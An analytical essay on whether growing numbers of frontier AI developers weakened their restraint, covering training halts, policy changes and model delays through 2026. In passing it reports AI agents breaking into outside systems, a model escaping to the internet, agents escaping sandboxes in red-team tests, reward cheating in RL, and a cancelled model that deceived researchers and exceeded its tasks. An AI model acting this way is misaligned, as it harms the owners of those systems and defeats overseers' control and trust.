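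GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card* (OpenAI, 2023), and OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts helped test it before the release. By then, Microsoft had already been using it in the Bing search engine for five weeks. OpenAI had fairly little to lose by waiting, because ChatGPT was already the most popular chatbot and no other developer had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters whom OpenAI had asked how to avoid setting off a race predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI still released the model in March.

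### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and committed the company to pause training if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. This first version allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. A version from October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy in April 2025, and a single careless rival can trigger either clause even if the others are careful.

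Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic explained that tests often could not clearly show whether a model was dangerous, which weakened the public case for strict measures, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that one company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels unless others did too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

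Ambiguous tests and hostile politics would have troubled Anthropic however many rivals it had. The need for others to act does depend on rivals, but the new condition concerns the size of Anthropic's lead, which only its closest rivals determine. More rivals can shrink a lead, as they do on average in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But OpenAI and Google, the only other developers to have held the lead since 2023, probably did more than the newcomers to keep Anthropic's lead small.

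Government pressure is a less likely cause. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic that same week to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, but those limits covered what customers could do with the model, and Anthropic kept them.

Anthropic was more cautious in the next few months than its new policy required. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, reports Amodei's October statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in the same month that it began its longest known delay since 2022.

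### The halts of August and September 2026

Most of the 2026 halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after the main training run in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can also learn to earn the reward by cheating. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed their RL environments for what their agents did that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and another during a British government test.

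On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might cross OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability prompted the pause, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

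Kaplan argued in February that it made little sense to commit alone to restraint. Altman now said that the whole field needed shared standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, an expense that continues after a pause ends.

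Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped its higher-risk RL for several weeks. Most of its RL had resumed by then, but some environments stayed closed until staff had checked them or the company had updated its automatic monitor, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Some of Anthropic's caution predated the summer's incidents, as it had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

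OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. RL resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

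### Shelved and postponed models

In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI publicly gave a milder explanation, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

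Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI, which was already behind Anthropic. Google overtook both before OpenAI had a replacement ready. GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers got a new version two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on the planned date.

It is harder to judge how much Meta gave up. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A month later, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had released Muse Wonder Full by November, but it is unclear whether that was the delayed model.

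On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's main training run, called pretraining, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and called it very substantial because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Smaller research runs continued and made up for part of the lost time, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although it had updated its Fable and Mythos models that month.

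Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned a postponement of more than a month in its October stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus doesn't show how much the delay slowed Anthropic's progress.

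Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and the race with other companies. If that's right, the gap between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much competition reduces restraint. But Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it.

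### Shorter delays, but more of them

| What the developer held back | Length | Frontier developers then | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version, 2019 | 9 months | A handful | Little sign of misuse, and a published copy |
| Google's chatbots, 2021–2023 | Nearly 2 years | A handful | ChatGPT |
| Claude, 2022–2023 | 9 to 12 months | A handful | ChatGPT |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | 7 months | A handful | OpenAI judged it ready |
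| Mythos, 2026 | About 4 months | About a dozen | Unclear |
| OpenAI's RL, August 2026 | 2 weeks | About a dozen | Tighter controls |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL, August 2026 | Several weeks | About a dozen | Tighter controls, with some environments still closed |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | 11 days | About a dozen | Repairs and no internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | For good | About a dozen | A successor after about 7 weeks |
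| A Muse model, 2026 | Unknown | About a dozen | Unknown |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | About a dozen | Still in force in early December |

Delays were mostly much shorter in 2026, as we would expect if more rivals make restraint harder, but they were also more frequent. The table has four cases from 2019 to 2023 and seven from 2026 alone. Publicity may explain some of the increase, since journalists and investors now follow these companies closely and a developer can gain from announcing its caution.

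The earlier delays also set developers back less per week, because each held back a finished model while the developer could go on training better ones. Halting training postpones later models too. AI progress had also sped up. According to UNN, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a six-week halt gives up as much progress as a halt of nearly twelve weeks would have without AI's help. This is still much less than the seven months that OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-4.

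Some observers think all these delays are too small to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

### Testing time and safety reports

No public data series tracks how long developers wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers rarely publish the date when training ended, though OpenAI published the month for GPT-4. The date is also hard to define now that a developer may keep training one base model for months and release several versions of it.

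Evidence on outside testing is also thin. The Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, while one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. Several of the newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both accounts may be true. GPT-4 was also unusual as the first model of its size, and by 2025 OpenAI was releasing new models every few months. Two examples from one company don't establish an industry-wide trend.

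No one has published a regular count of the share of releases that come with a safety report. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after release. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. These cases don't show whether releasing models before a safety report, or without one, had become more common.

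The closest thing to a measure of restraint over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The number of frontier developers rose throughout, so that growth can't explain both the increase and the fall in scores. The researchers also changed the criteria and the list of companies between editions, and the index measures openness, which is only loosely related to how long a company tests a model or whether it holds one back.

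### Explanations other than the number of rivals

Incidents best explain the timing of the August and September halts. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped within weeks of learning that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI stopped again when a model escaped in September. Anthropic delayed Mythos before these incidents, so that delay needs another explanation.

Legal exposure may have added to the pressure. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. This could explain why they repaired their test environments quickly. It is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI would cancel a model over its conduct in internal tests, or why Anthropic would postpone a training run that had not begun.

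The Trump administration opposed a slowdown, so it probably did not push developers to pause. The prospect of future laws is a more plausible influence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were building. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it can restrain itself, or to adopt early the rules it wants its rivals to face.

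Employees also pushed for restraint. More than 1,100 people at leading developers had signed the July statement on pacing, and Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. This pressure could even grow with the number of rivals, because a researcher who dislikes one company's conduct has more places to go.

The idea that developers show more restraint when they have a larger lead fits GPT-4 and the wording of Anthropic's new policy, but it fits the other cases from 2026 poorly. OpenAI was behind when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic was only three points ahead when it announced its delay of pretraining.

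Competition with a single close rival best explains the events of 2022 and 2023. In 2026, competition between close rivals may have encouraged restraint instead. Anthropic disclosed its pause 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its own, and on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's essay. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. But both companies' agents had caused similar incidents, so each might have paused regardless of what the other did.

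In each of these cases, some other explanation works at least as well as the number of rivals. That number hardly changed in the winter of 2022–2023, when restraint collapsed, or between February and August 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge and two developers then halted training. It helps most in explaining the February rewrite and the 14-day wait, because in both cases a developer promised less than it would have wanted all developers to promise together. But one or two close competitors could have had the same effect.

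### Crowding or visible harm

Some evidence suggests that restraint declined as the number of frontier developers grew. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, while its 2026 policy depends on having a lead. Typical delays fell from months to weeks, and at least one developer reportedly shortened its tests. But models also became far more profitable over those years, which would make waiting more expensive even without new rivals.

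The other reading is that developers hold back when they can see harm, however many rivals they have. The halts of August and September 2026 support this, since they followed damage to real systems and came during intense competition. But they ended as soon as the developer had made repairs, so they are better evidence that companies will stop to fix a known fault than that they would stop for a danger nobody had yet experienced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

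The two readings are compatible because a pledge and a halt are different kinds of decision. A pledge binds a developer in circumstances it can't foresee, including what its rivals will be doing, so it has more to worry about when it has more rivals. A developer that halts training after an incident already knows the danger and can often guess that its rivals face it too. The incidents of 2026 made the danger look greater, which may have hidden an effect of having more rivals that would be visible in a year with fewer incidents.

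Anthropic's decision in January 2027 on whether to extend its delay will be more informative than the halts that followed incidents, because the company will have to decide with OpenAI and Google close behind and possibly without a new incident to justify waiting. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
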